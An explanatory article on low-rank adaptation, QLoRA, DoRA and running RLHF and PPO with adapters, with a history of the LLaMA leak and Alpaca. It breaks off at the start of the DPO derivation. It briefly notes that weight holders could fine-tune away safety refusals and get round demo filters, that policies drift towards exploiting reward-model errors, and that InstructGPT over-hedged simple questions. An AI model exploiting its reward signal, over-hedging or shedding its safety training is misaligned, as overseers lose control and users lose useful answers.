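# Low-Rank Adaptation, RLHF and the Spread of Models Derived from Open Base Models

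## Base models, fine-tuning and how outside developers came to adapt them

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes how a large language model behaves by training a small add-on while the model's original parameters stay fixed. Developers use it to give an existing model a new task, style of answering or specialist subject at a fraction of the cost of retraining the whole model. They can combine it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximise a score based on people's judgements of answers. RLHF helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. Since early 2023, capable models have circulated as downloadable files, and people outside the large laboratories have used both methods to make their own versions.

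### What a base model is

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. The procedure splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Most of the weights are arranged in rectangular grids called weight matrices. Multiplying a list by a matrix gives a new list in which every entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. The model applies dozens of layers of these multiplications before it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

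The smallest of the LLaMA models, which Meta announced in February 2023, has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, according to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). The attention part of each layer, which relates tokens to one another, has four square matrices of that width, each with about 16.8 million weights. Across all the layers, these matrices account for roughly 2.1 billion of the model's 6.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning changes matrices like these or, with LoRA, leaves them unchanged and trains a small correction to them.

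The weights start out random. In pretraining, a program runs the model on a stretch of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. Touvron and colleagues repeated this on one trillion tokens for their smallest model and 1.4 trillion for their largest. Two thirds of the text came from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The smallest model took 82,432 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and the largest took more than a million. Few can pay for that much computing, and Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, still describe pretraining at the scale of the leading models as open only to a small number of organisations.

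A base model continues the text it is given. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) explained in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that such a model will complete "The first man on the moon was", but someone who wanted a poem about pandas had to type "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let the model continue. Asking directly did not always work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, a plausible continuation, since one writing exercise often follows another on the web.

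Post-training is everything developers do to a model's weights after pretraining to make the model useful and acceptable. It includes safety training, which teaches a model to refuse or handle harmful requests. Post-training takes far less computing than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues put the pretraining of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work at a million billion operations per second), their supervised fine-tuning at 4.9 and their reinforcement learning at 60. The two later steps together used less than 2 percent as much computing as pretraining. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model only briefly on instructions, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 63.4 to 68.9 percent.

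Researchers usually take such results to mean that the base model already holds most of the language, facts and skills, and that post-training largely changes which of them appear in its answers and in what form. Developers can therefore adapt the same pretrained weights to many uses, and each pays only for post-training, which costs far less than pretraining. The choice of examples still matters a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, but their labelers preferred the answers of the RLHF-trained model, which had learned from far fewer prompts, nearly four times out of five.

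Outside developers need a model's weights to do any of this. A company may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send in text through an application programming interface (API), or it may publish them for anyone to download, run and change. A model whose weights are published this way has open weights, even if the training data and code are not released.

### The three stages of RLHF

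RLHF began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers then tried it on summarising text. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to many kinds of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Later open projects adopted their three stages, which were fine-tuning on human-written examples, training a reward model on human rankings of outputs, and using reinforcement learning to optimise the language model against that reward model.

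Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model learns to predict the next token, as it does in pretraining, but on different text.

To produce training data for the reward model, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which is quicker than writing good answers. Four ranked answers give six pairs and nine give 36, and each pair records which answer a person preferred. The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number, and the team trained it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.

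A reward model is trained on people's preferences between answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked their models what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose one answer is that the pumpkin bursts, and another is that nobody can predict the result because too many factors are involved. A half-trained reward model scores the plain answer 0.7 and the cautious one 0.2 (invented figures). The difference between the scores gives the model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer each answer, here 38 percent for the cautious one. If the labeler chooses the cautious answer, training adjusts the model's weights to raise that answer's score slightly and lower the other's. Over many thousands of pairs, the model learns to score answers that no person has read.

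InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, including the one about the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions partly caused this, because they had told labelers to reward answers that showed humility about what the model knew.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the SFT model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the SFT model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. If it is trained on the score alone, it will drift towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The team therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the score whenever the policy's output probabilities moved away from those of the reference policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model.

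Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues themselves raise the question of whose preferences these were. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and they followed guidelines written by OpenAI's researchers. InstructGPT also followed most harmful instructions, because its training put helpfulness first. The researchers pointed out that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse. This training would work by adjusting the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights could adjust them further and possibly undo the refusals.

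### How outsiders got hold of the weights, 2021 to 2023

LoRA is older than InstructGPT. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft had in mind an organisation that owns one very large model and has to run many specialised versions of it. Full fine-tuning, in which every parameter may change, produces a complete copy of the model for each task, so a hundred versions of GPT-3 at 350 gigabytes each fill about 35 terabytes. With LoRA, the organisation stores one shared copy and a hundred adapters, which are small sets of trained matrices. At 35 megabytes per adapter, the total is about 354 gigabytes. LoRA also reduced the GPU memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

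Outside developers could not download GPT-3, so these savings were of little use to them until they could get a comparable base model. OPT, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX were open alternatives, but Touvron and colleagues judged that none could compete with the best closed models.

Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 set off the wave of outside adaptation, although its terms did not make the weights openly available. The version with 13 billion parameters ran on a single GPU and beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of the size. In *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February, Meta AI offered the models under a noncommercial licence and promised to grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. On 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, somebody posted a torrent of the files on the forum 4chan.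 Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model.

Willison kept a list of the developments that followed, which came almost daily. On Saturday 11 March, a developer reported that llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers, could run the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi with 4 gigabytes of memory, at ten seconds per token. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, made this possible by shrinking the file from about 13.5 gigabytes to 4. A simple installer came out on Sunday. By Monday the model was running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later an older phone reached one token per second.

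Also on that Monday, 13 March, a Stanford group released the recipe for an instruction-following LLaMA. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the smallest model on 52,000 examples obtained from one of OpenAI's models for less than $500. The training took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 GPU-hours, and cost under $100 at rental prices. Meta had used 82,432 GPU-hours to pretrain the same model. In a blind comparison with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89.

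That much-discussed near-tie deserves some caution. The judges were five of the student authors, the test covered single questions and answers, and Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca invented facts more often than its rival. Willison added that the judges had probably tested the full-sized model rather than the 4-gigabyte version that ran on phones, and he had seen no robust comparison between the two. The Stanford group used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, and the low price came from LLaMA's availability, machine-written examples and rented GPUs.

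Others repeated the process almost immediately. By 16 March the hosting company Replicate had trained its own copy and published instructions for doing the same (Willison, 2023). In mid-April Vicuna, another model fine-tuned from LLaMA, was running in a web browser. On 19 April Willison (2023) described LLaVA, a model derived from Vicuna that added a vision model so that it could answer questions about pictures. On 4 May he posted a leaked Google document titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI".

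Training a model on hobby hardware is much harder than running one, and LoRA did make the difference for training. Li and colleagues give a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of GPU memory per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, so a model of 7 billion parameters needs about 112 gigabytes, which takes several data-centre GPUs. With LoRA, an individual can fine-tune LLaMA-7B on one consumer card with 24 gigabytes, and LoRA combined with quantization has made it possible to fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters on a single 48-gigabyte GPU. Reinforcement learning needs more memory because it has to hold several models at once. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used LoRA to run that stage on LLaMA-7B with two A100s. An existing open package needed eight, and a machine with that many cost around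 $200,000. Two A100s are still not hobby equipment, but a university group can rent them.

Meta followed with Llama 2 in July 2023, and other companies released their own model families. In an April 2026 survey, Li and colleagues name Meta's LLaMA, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen among the leading families. They describe fine-tuning open weights as the accessible route for everyone who cannot pretrain a model. They do not rank the three families by how often developers build on them.

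### What the original developer can no longer do

Taori and colleagues put a content filter on Alpaca's public demonstration and a watermark in its output, but they conceded from the start that people could circumvent both once the weights were released or once they trained their own versions. The protections applied only to the demonstration, which the group later took down because of hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies. The group could not withdraw the training recipe in the same way, and Meta could not add a filter to a copy of LLaMA on somebody else's disk or see what that person was doing with it.

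On 6 June 2023, two United States senators, Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*, they warned that once an open model is public, it stays available to bad actors permanently. A year earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had been more hopeful, imagining models that different groups could easily fine-tune to their own values as one way to address the fact that no single system can satisfy everybody. Both expectations assume that adapting a model is cheap and that the original developer does not control the adapted copies. When both conditions hold, how do they affect the quality of the models, their safety training and the ability of anyone to oversee them?

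## How low-rank adaptation works

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of all the changes made during training. In full fine-tuning, ΔW can be any matrix of the same size as W. LoRA restricts ΔW to the product of two much smaller matrices, and trains those two while W stays fixed.

### The formula

Hu and colleagues define the adapted matrix as

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

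W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The developer chooses the rank r and the constant α before training. When a list x of k numbers reaches W, the model computes Wx as before. It also multiplies x by A, which reduces it to r numbers, and then by B, which expands those to d numbers. It scales this result by α/r and adds it to Wx.

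For example, suppose the rank r is 1, B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1). Their product BA is a three-by-three matrix with rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of A. At rank 2, every row is a weighted sum of two shared rows, and at rank 8 it is a weighted sum of eight.

At a given rank, an adapter saves proportionally more on a larger matrix. One attention matrix in the smallest LLaMA has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × 4,096 entries in A and the same number in B, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39 percent of the original. In general, a rank-r adapter for a d × k matrix has r(d + k) entries, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, a rank-8 adapter is only 0.13 percent of the size of the matrix.

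Hu and colleagues usually adapted two of the four attention matrices in each layer, the query and value matrices. Doing the same at rank 8 in all 32 layers of the smallest LLaMA gives 64 adapted matrices and about 4.2 million trained parameters, or 0.06 percent of the model. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and others at the American AI company Thinking Machines, includes a much larger adapter, with 700 million parameters. It has rank 256 and covers all the weight matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

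### Random A, zero B

Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B. The product BA is zero, so the adapted model gives the same answers as the base model until the first update.

If A also started at zero, training would never begin. Write g for the error signal at the matrix's output, which records how the model's error would change if each output number rose slightly. Full fine-tuning uses g to compute a gradient for W, the direction in which to adjust each entry. LoRA skips that calculation and computes gradients for the two small matrices. Leaving out the factor α/r, they are

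gradient for B = g(Ax)ᵀ

gradient for A = (Bᵀg)xᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. The gradient for B contains A, and the gradient for A contains B, so two zero matrices would both receive a gradient of zero. With a random A, B moves at the first step, and A starts to move once B is no longer zero.

Early in training, while B is still very small, changes to A barely affect the model. As B grows, the same change to A has more effect, so the effective learning rate rises even if the developer keeps the nominal rate constant. Thinking Machines therefore recommends a higher learning rate for short runs than for long ones.

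W receives no gradient, but the error signal still has to pass back through it to reach the adapters in earlier layers. The GPU must therefore hold the whole base model and compute with it during training, which limits how much memory and computation LoRA can save.

### The factor α/r

BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. At the first step, each of these matrices changes by the same amount on average. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Without this division, a rank-64 adapter would start out changing the model eight times as much as a rank-8 adapter at the same learning rate. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves for different ranks so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making their program ignore the rank. The curves separated later, but the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between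 rank 4 and rank 512.

The constant α sets the overall strength of the adapter. Hu and colleagues set it to the first rank they tried and did not change it. They trained with Adam, a standard optimizer that sets the size of its steps using running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. With Adam, changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. Thinking Machines used α = 32, a common default, and could not improve on the usual settings.

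A developer can adjust four settings: α, the size of the random numbers in A, and a separate learning rate for each of the two matrices. Only two combinations of these settings affect training. For example, halving α and doubling B's learning rate leaves the course of training unchanged under an idealised Adam. LoRA+, a variant from 2024, gives B a higher learning rate than A. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) contains a proof that, under stated conditions that include no weight decay or gradient clipping, LoRA+ takes the model through the same weights as ordinary LoRA with a larger α. In a comparison that tunes the learning rates for LoRA+ but leaves α fixed for LoRA, LoRA+ could therefore show a gain that a larger α would also have produced.

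### Merging the adapter into the weights

Because BA has the same shape as W, a developer can add the two together after training and save the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model has the same layers as the base model and performs the same number of multiplications, so it runs at the same speed.

Earlier methods lacked this property. One inserts small new layers between the existing ones, which slows the model because the GPU has to finish each layer before starting the next. Hu and colleagues timed this on a medium-sized GPT-2. For a single short text, the unmodified model took 19.8 milliseconds, and two versions with inserted layers took 23.9 and 25.8, or 21 and 30 percent longer. With 32 longer texts at once, the delay shrank to 2 or 3 percent because the GPU had enough work to do in parallel. Another family of methods trains extra tokens that go in front of the user's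 text, and Li and colleagues note that these lengthen the text the model has to process.

An operator can undo a merge by subtracting BA to recover W, and can then add a different adapter. However, a merged model takes up as much disk space as the base model and applies the same adapter to every request, so operators who serve many adapters at once keep them separate from the base weights.

### Why a low rank might be enough

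The idea behind LoRA came from an experiment on how few numbers need to be trained to fine-tune a model. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) used a fixed random mapping to turn a short list of numbers into changes to all of a model's weights. They trained only the list and looked for the shortest one that reached 90 percent of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, 207 numbers were enough for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a similar task with pairs of questions needed 774.

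Larger models generally needed shorter lists. When the researchers pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch, the required length also fell steadily during pretraining. They concluded that pretraining gives a model a compact way to represent many language tasks, so fine-tuning has little left to specify. The 90 percent standard is lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85 percent accuracy, the short list only has to reach 76.5 percent, and always giving the more common answer to yes-or-no questions scores at least 50 percent.

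Hu and colleagues extended the idea and proposed that the change to each weight matrix, ΔW, has a low "intrinsic rank". The earlier result does not imply this, so the hypothesis needed its own evidence. A random projection of 207 parameters changes all the entries of a matrix, and the resulting ΔW normally has full rank even though few numbers control it.

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" tested different ranks on GPT-3 with two tasks: translating questions into database queries, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With adapters on the query and value matrices, rank 1 scored 73.4 and 91.3 percent, and rank 64 scored 73.5 and 91.4 percent, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The choice of matrices had a larger effect. With adapters on the query matrices alone, accuracy on the database task was at most 70.5 percent at the ranks tested.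 On that task, rank 4 on both kinds of matrix beat rank 8 on the query matrices alone by about three points, with the same number of trained parameters.

Hu and colleagues also compared a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter trained from the same model. Only the strongest directions in the two adapters overlapped substantially, so they inferred that most of the extra directions in the larger adapter held noise from training.

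To see what the adapter changes, the researchers took an original query matrix W from GPT-3 and measured how strongly it acts in the directions used by a rank-4 adapter. W's strength in those directions was 0.32, compared with 0.02 in random directions and 21.67 in its own strongest ones. The adapter's change had a strength of 6.91, more than 20 times that of W in the same directions. In this case fine-tuning mostly amplified something weakly present in the base model, which fits the common view that post-training brings out abilities the model already has.

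Both tasks were in English and fairly narrow. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and they suggested that retraining the whole model could do better on a task in a language that was not in the pretraining data.

### Different matrices, same update

Training settles on particular numbers for A and B, but the numbers themselves are partly arbitrary. If you double every entry of B and halve every entry of A, the product BA does not change, and neither does the model's behaviour. More generally, for any invertible r by r matrix Q,

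BA = (BQ)(Q⁻¹A)

because Q and its inverse cancel. Researchers call this gauge freedom. At rank 8, Q has 64 entries, so 64 of the 65,536 trained numbers in the earlier example are redundant.

The redundancy takes up almost no storage, but it can mislead anyone who works with A and B separately. Suppose two hospitals train adapters on their own records and send them to a server that averages the B matrices and the A matrices. Suppose also that the adapters are identical except that every entry of both matrices has the opposite sign in one of them. The minus signs cancel in the product, so both adapters change the model in the same way. But the averaged B and A matrices are both zero, so the combined adapter does nothing. The server can avoid this problem by averaging the products BA instead. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) presents the general version of the problem for training spread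 over many machines and treats an update as a class of equivalent pairs.

A related difficulty arises when people try to find out what an adapter has learned by deleting one of its r components and observing what changes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the size of the change depends on which of the equivalent pairs of B and A the adapter uses. Across these pairs, the change has a lower limit but no upper one, even though the intact adapters all behave identically. Inspectors should therefore examine the product BA before drawing conclusions from a single row or column.

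The choice of pair can also affect training. Plain gradient descent treats rotated versions of the same pair alike, but Adam scales the step for each number separately, so a rotation that leaves BA unchanged can still change Adam's next step. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes a test of this with "twin" networks, which start out computing the same function and see the same data in the same order. If the twins drift apart by more than numerical noise would explain, the optimizer has broken the symmetry. LoRA has the same symmetry as the attention matrices in that experiment.

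### Counting the memory

Most of the memory in full fine-tuning holds values used to update the weights. The GPU usually calculates with 16-bit numbers and keeps more precise 32-bit copies of the weights for the updates. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, gives the standard count for the Adam optimizer. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy of the weight and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages, for a total of 16 bytes. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same breakdown.

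A fixed weight needs only the first 2 bytes because it has no gradient or optimizer state. Storing it in 4 bits reduces this to half a byte. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the totals are as follows.

| Method | Bytes per base parameter | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 16 | about 112 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit base model | 2 | about 14 GB plus the adapter |
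| LoRA, 4-bit base model | 0.5 | about 3.5 GB plus the adapter |

The adapter still needs the full 16 bytes per parameter, but for the 4.2 million parameters counted above that comes to only 67 megabytes.

The GPU also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results it keeps while processing a text so that it can compute gradients afterwards. Activations take more memory as the texts get longer or more numerous. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) measured the memory for the smallest LLaMA with 4-bit weights and one text at a time. The base model took 5,048 megabytes, noticeably more than the simple count suggests, and the adapter weights took 26. The gradients for the adapters' inputs took 567 megabytes, or about 18 per text if the GPU recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. Making the adapter smaller would have saved almost no memory, so Dettmers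 and colleagues concluded that developers can put adapters on every large matrix in the model without using much more.

Hu and colleagues reported that low-rank adaptation cut GPT-3's training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. This fits this pattern, because 175 billion weights at 2 bytes each take up 350 gigabytes, so the base model accounted for nearly all the remaining memory. The original 1.2 terabytes is about 7 bytes per parameter, while the 16-byte count would give 2.8 terabytes. The size of the saving therefore depends on the kind of full fine-tuning used for comparison.

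Storage shrank far more, because a saved adapter does not include the base model. A GPT-3 adapter with rank 4 on the query and value matrices holds about 18 million numbers and takes up 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the full model.

### Two thirds of the arithmetic

LoRA reduces computation much less than it reduces memory. Take a square matrix with N rows and N columns. For each token, full fine-tuning performs three large calculations with it, each of which takes N² multiplications and additions:

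- computing the output Wx
- passing the error signal back through W to the layer before
- computing the gradient for W

LoRA still computes the output and the error signal in full. It skips the gradient for W but adds work on A and B, which Thinking Machines puts at 6Nr operations. The total is 2N² + 6Nr, compared with 3N² for full fine-tuning. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, this is 33.8 million operations against 50.3 million, or 67 percent. At rank 256 the share rises to 79 percent. The count excludes the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which can be considerable for long texts.

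Hu and colleagues processed 32.5 tokens per second on each GPU when they fully fine-tuned GPT-3. With LoRA they processed 43.1, so training on the same text took about a quarter less time. LoRA's main benefit is that training fits on a smaller machine, and it speeds up training on a given machine only modestly.

### QLoRA

Once the optimizer no longer stores data for the base model's weights, the weights take up most of the memory. Developers could already shrink a model by quantization to run it, but the existing methods failed during training. QLoRA avoids this problem by storing the base model's weights in 4 bits and never updating them. The GPU converts each weight matrix back to 16 bits for each calculation, and training updates only a 16-bit adapter.

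Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. QLoRA divides the weights into blocks of 64 and finds the largest magnitude in each block. If that magnitude is 0.08, a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.03 / 0.08 = 0.375. The program then finds the nearest value in a list of 16 between −1 and 1, and stores its position in the list. To recover the approximate weight, it looks up that value and multiplies it by 0.08.

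The weights of a pretrained model cluster around zero in a bell curve, so evenly spaced values would be wasteful. Dettmers and colleagues designed a format called 4-bit NormalFloat, in which the permitted values are closer together near zero and further apart towards the ends, so that each represents about the same number of weights. They compared formats across several model families by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. NormalFloat averaged 27.4, the better of two 4-bit floating-point formats 29.5, and ordinary 4-bit integers 34.3.

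Each block of 64 weights also needs its own 32-bit scaling number (0.08 in the example), which adds half a bit per weight. Double quantization compresses these scaling numbers to 8 bits each and adds one 32-bit scaling number for every 256 of them. This reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight, saving about 3 gigabytes in a model with 65 billion parameters.

Paged optimizers handle sudden peaks in memory use, which occur when a batch contains unusually long texts. They move the optimizer's data to the computer's main memory when the GPU is full and bring it back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues considered paging essential for fitting their largest models on one GPU, but they gave no detailed measurements because such peaks are rare. They reported that paging caused no slowdown for the 65-billion-parameter model at a batch size of 16.

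With all three, fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA took less than 48 gigabytes of memory instead of more than 780, and the team did it on a single professional GPU in 24 hours. Fine-tuning a 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes. The lower precision did little harm in the team's tests. Averaged over four sizes of LLaMA and two training sets, models trained with QLoRA scored 53.1 percent on MMLU, compared with 53.0 percent for models trained with LoRA on 16-bit weights.

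### DoRA

Other variants change the form of the update itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. When they compared fine-tuned versions of a model for images and text, they found that LoRA tended to change lengths and directions in proportion. Full fine-tuning could make a large change to one and a small change to the other. DoRA therefore trains the lengths separately:

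W′ = m(W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

The division scales every column to length 1, and m is a trained list that gives each column its new length. At the start, m holds the original lengths and BA is zero, so training again begins from the base model. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, m adds 4,096 numbers to the 65,536 of a rank-8 adapter. A developer can merge the result into an ordinary weight matrix. On a set of commonsense reasoning tasks, Liu and colleagues reported gains over LoRA of 3.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but only 1.0 for the 13-billion-parameter version. According to *DoRAN* (2025), which proposes a remedy, the division can make gradients explode when the length in the denominator becomes very small.

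## How RLHF is run with adapters

Developers can use LoRA with any training objective that has a gradient, including those used in all three stages of RLHF. The reinforcement learning stage demands the most from hardware, because it usually keeps four large models in memory and spends much of its time generating text. With adapters, those models can share one set of base weights.

### Training the reward model

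For a prompt x, write y₁ for the answer that a person preferred and y₂ for the other one. The reward model gives them the scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), and training lowers the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. In the cannonball example, the labeler chose the cautious answer, which scored 0.2 against 0.7 for the plain one. The difference is −0.5, so σ gives 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. If training moves the two scores to 0.5 and 0.4, the difference becomes 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.64.

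Adding 10 to every score would leave this loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers often shift the scores so that the SFT model's answers average zero, which makes PPO more stable.

### One step of PPO

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy writes an answer to each one, and the program records the probability the policy gave each token it chose. Sun and colleagues, whose LLaMA experiments needed only two GPUs, collected 256 answers at a time.

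The reward model then gives each finished answer a single score. The reference policy reads the same answer, and the program notes how probable each token would have been under that policy. Writing π for the policy's probability of token t and π_ref for the reference policy's, the reward for the token is

R_t = −β (log π − log π_ref)

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The constant β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Sun and colleagues used 0.02. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.3, the token costs 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014. That looks negligible, but a hundred such tokens cost 1.4, enough to cancel a good score from the reward model.

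Next the program has to decide which tokens deserve credit for the result. A value model predicts, at each point in the answer, how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.4 before a token and 0.6 after it. The token seems to have improved the answer's prospects by 0.2, less its KL penalty. In symbols, the surprise at token t is

δ_t = R_t + V_{t+1} − V_t

where V_t is the prediction before the token. The advantage of a token, Â_t, adds up this surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights:

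Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, the program relies entirely on the value model's next prediction, and with λ = 1, it uses only the reward that followed. Developers choose a value in between. The value model learns from the same answers by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards.

Finally, the program updates the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. It maximises the average of

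min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t)

where ρ_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function replaces values outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range.

If ε = 0.2 and the probability of a token with an advantage of 1 has already risen from 0.30 to 0.39, the ratio is 1.3. The smaller of the two terms is then 1.2, and raising the probability further does not increase it. If the advantage were −1, the two terms would be −1.3 and −1.2. The program would use −1.3 and still push the probability down, because the update had moved it in the wrong direction.

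Clipping limits how far the policy moves while it learns from one batch of answers. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so many small moves could still add up to a large change. The KL penalty counteracts this drift by penalizing divergence from a reference policy that stays the same throughout training.

### Four models in memory

PPO therefore needs a policy, a value model, a reward model and a reference policy. Developers usually start the value model as a copy of the reward model. With Adam and 16 bytes per trained parameter, the memory at 7 billion parameters is as follows:

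- 112 GB for the policy
- 112 GB for the value model
- 14 GB for the reward model, which only needs its 16-bit weights
- 14 GB for the reference policy

The total is 252 GB before activations, if all four models are the same size. A smaller reward model would reduce it.

Training the policy and value model with LoRA removes most of their optimizer data and leaves four 14 GB copies, or 56 GB. Santacroce and colleagues measured 53.2 GB for the models in this arrangement with the smallest LLaMA, which has slightly fewer than 7 billion parameters. They put the total with activations at 68 GB and extrapolated a total of 220 GB for full fine-tuning, which they considered too expensive to run.

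Much of the remaining 56 GB is duplication. If the policy consists of the SFT model plus an adapter, switching off the adapter gives the reference policy. Likewise, switching off the value model's adapter gives the reward model. Santacroce and colleagues used this method to reduce the number of full-sized models from four to two, saving about 20 percent of the memory with equivalent results.

They trained a single shared model with two output layers, one to predict tokens and the other to give a reward score, and then added separate adapters for the policy and the value model. This cut the models' memory use from 53.2 GB to 15.9 GB, and the team used the freed memory to process four answers at once instead of one. The time per answer fell from 18.75 seconds to 6.47, almost entirely because generation and scoring became faster.

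When the policy and value model shared one adapter, the result lost more comparisons than the SFT model it started from. With separate adapters, the shared network beat ordinary LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in comparisons judged by GPT-4, but lost to it on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to do both jobs.

### What switching off the adapter recovers

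Switching off the adapter gives the right reference policy only if the changes from the supervised stage are stored outside that adapter. Suppose a developer uses LoRA for both stages. After the supervised stage, an adapted matrix is W + B₁A₁, leaving out the scaling factor. If reinforcement learning continues to train the same adapter, switching it off gives W, the base model's matrix. The KL penalty would then pull the policy towards a model that continues text instead of following instructions.

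The developer can prevent this by merging B₁A₁ into W before adding a new adapter for reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the program can keep B₁A₁ fixed and train a second adapter, B₂A₂, on top of it, so that the policy uses W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Switching off only B₂A₂ then recovers the SFT model. The same applies to the reward model if it began as an adapter.

Software packages handle the problem differently. An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used post-training package, lists merging as one of three main options. Another is to load two full copies of the model, which works but is very inefficient. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* describes a switch that turns off every adapter and uses the base model as the reference, so a developer with an unmerged SFT adapter would get the wrong reference. This may not cause an error message, because the program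 can compute a KL penalty against any model with the same vocabulary.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the preference pairs to train the policy directly. It relies on a mathematical property of the KL-penalised objective. For a given prompt, the policy that best balances the reward r(x, y) against the penalty is proportional to

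π_ref(y) e^(r(x, y)/β)

Taking logarithms gives

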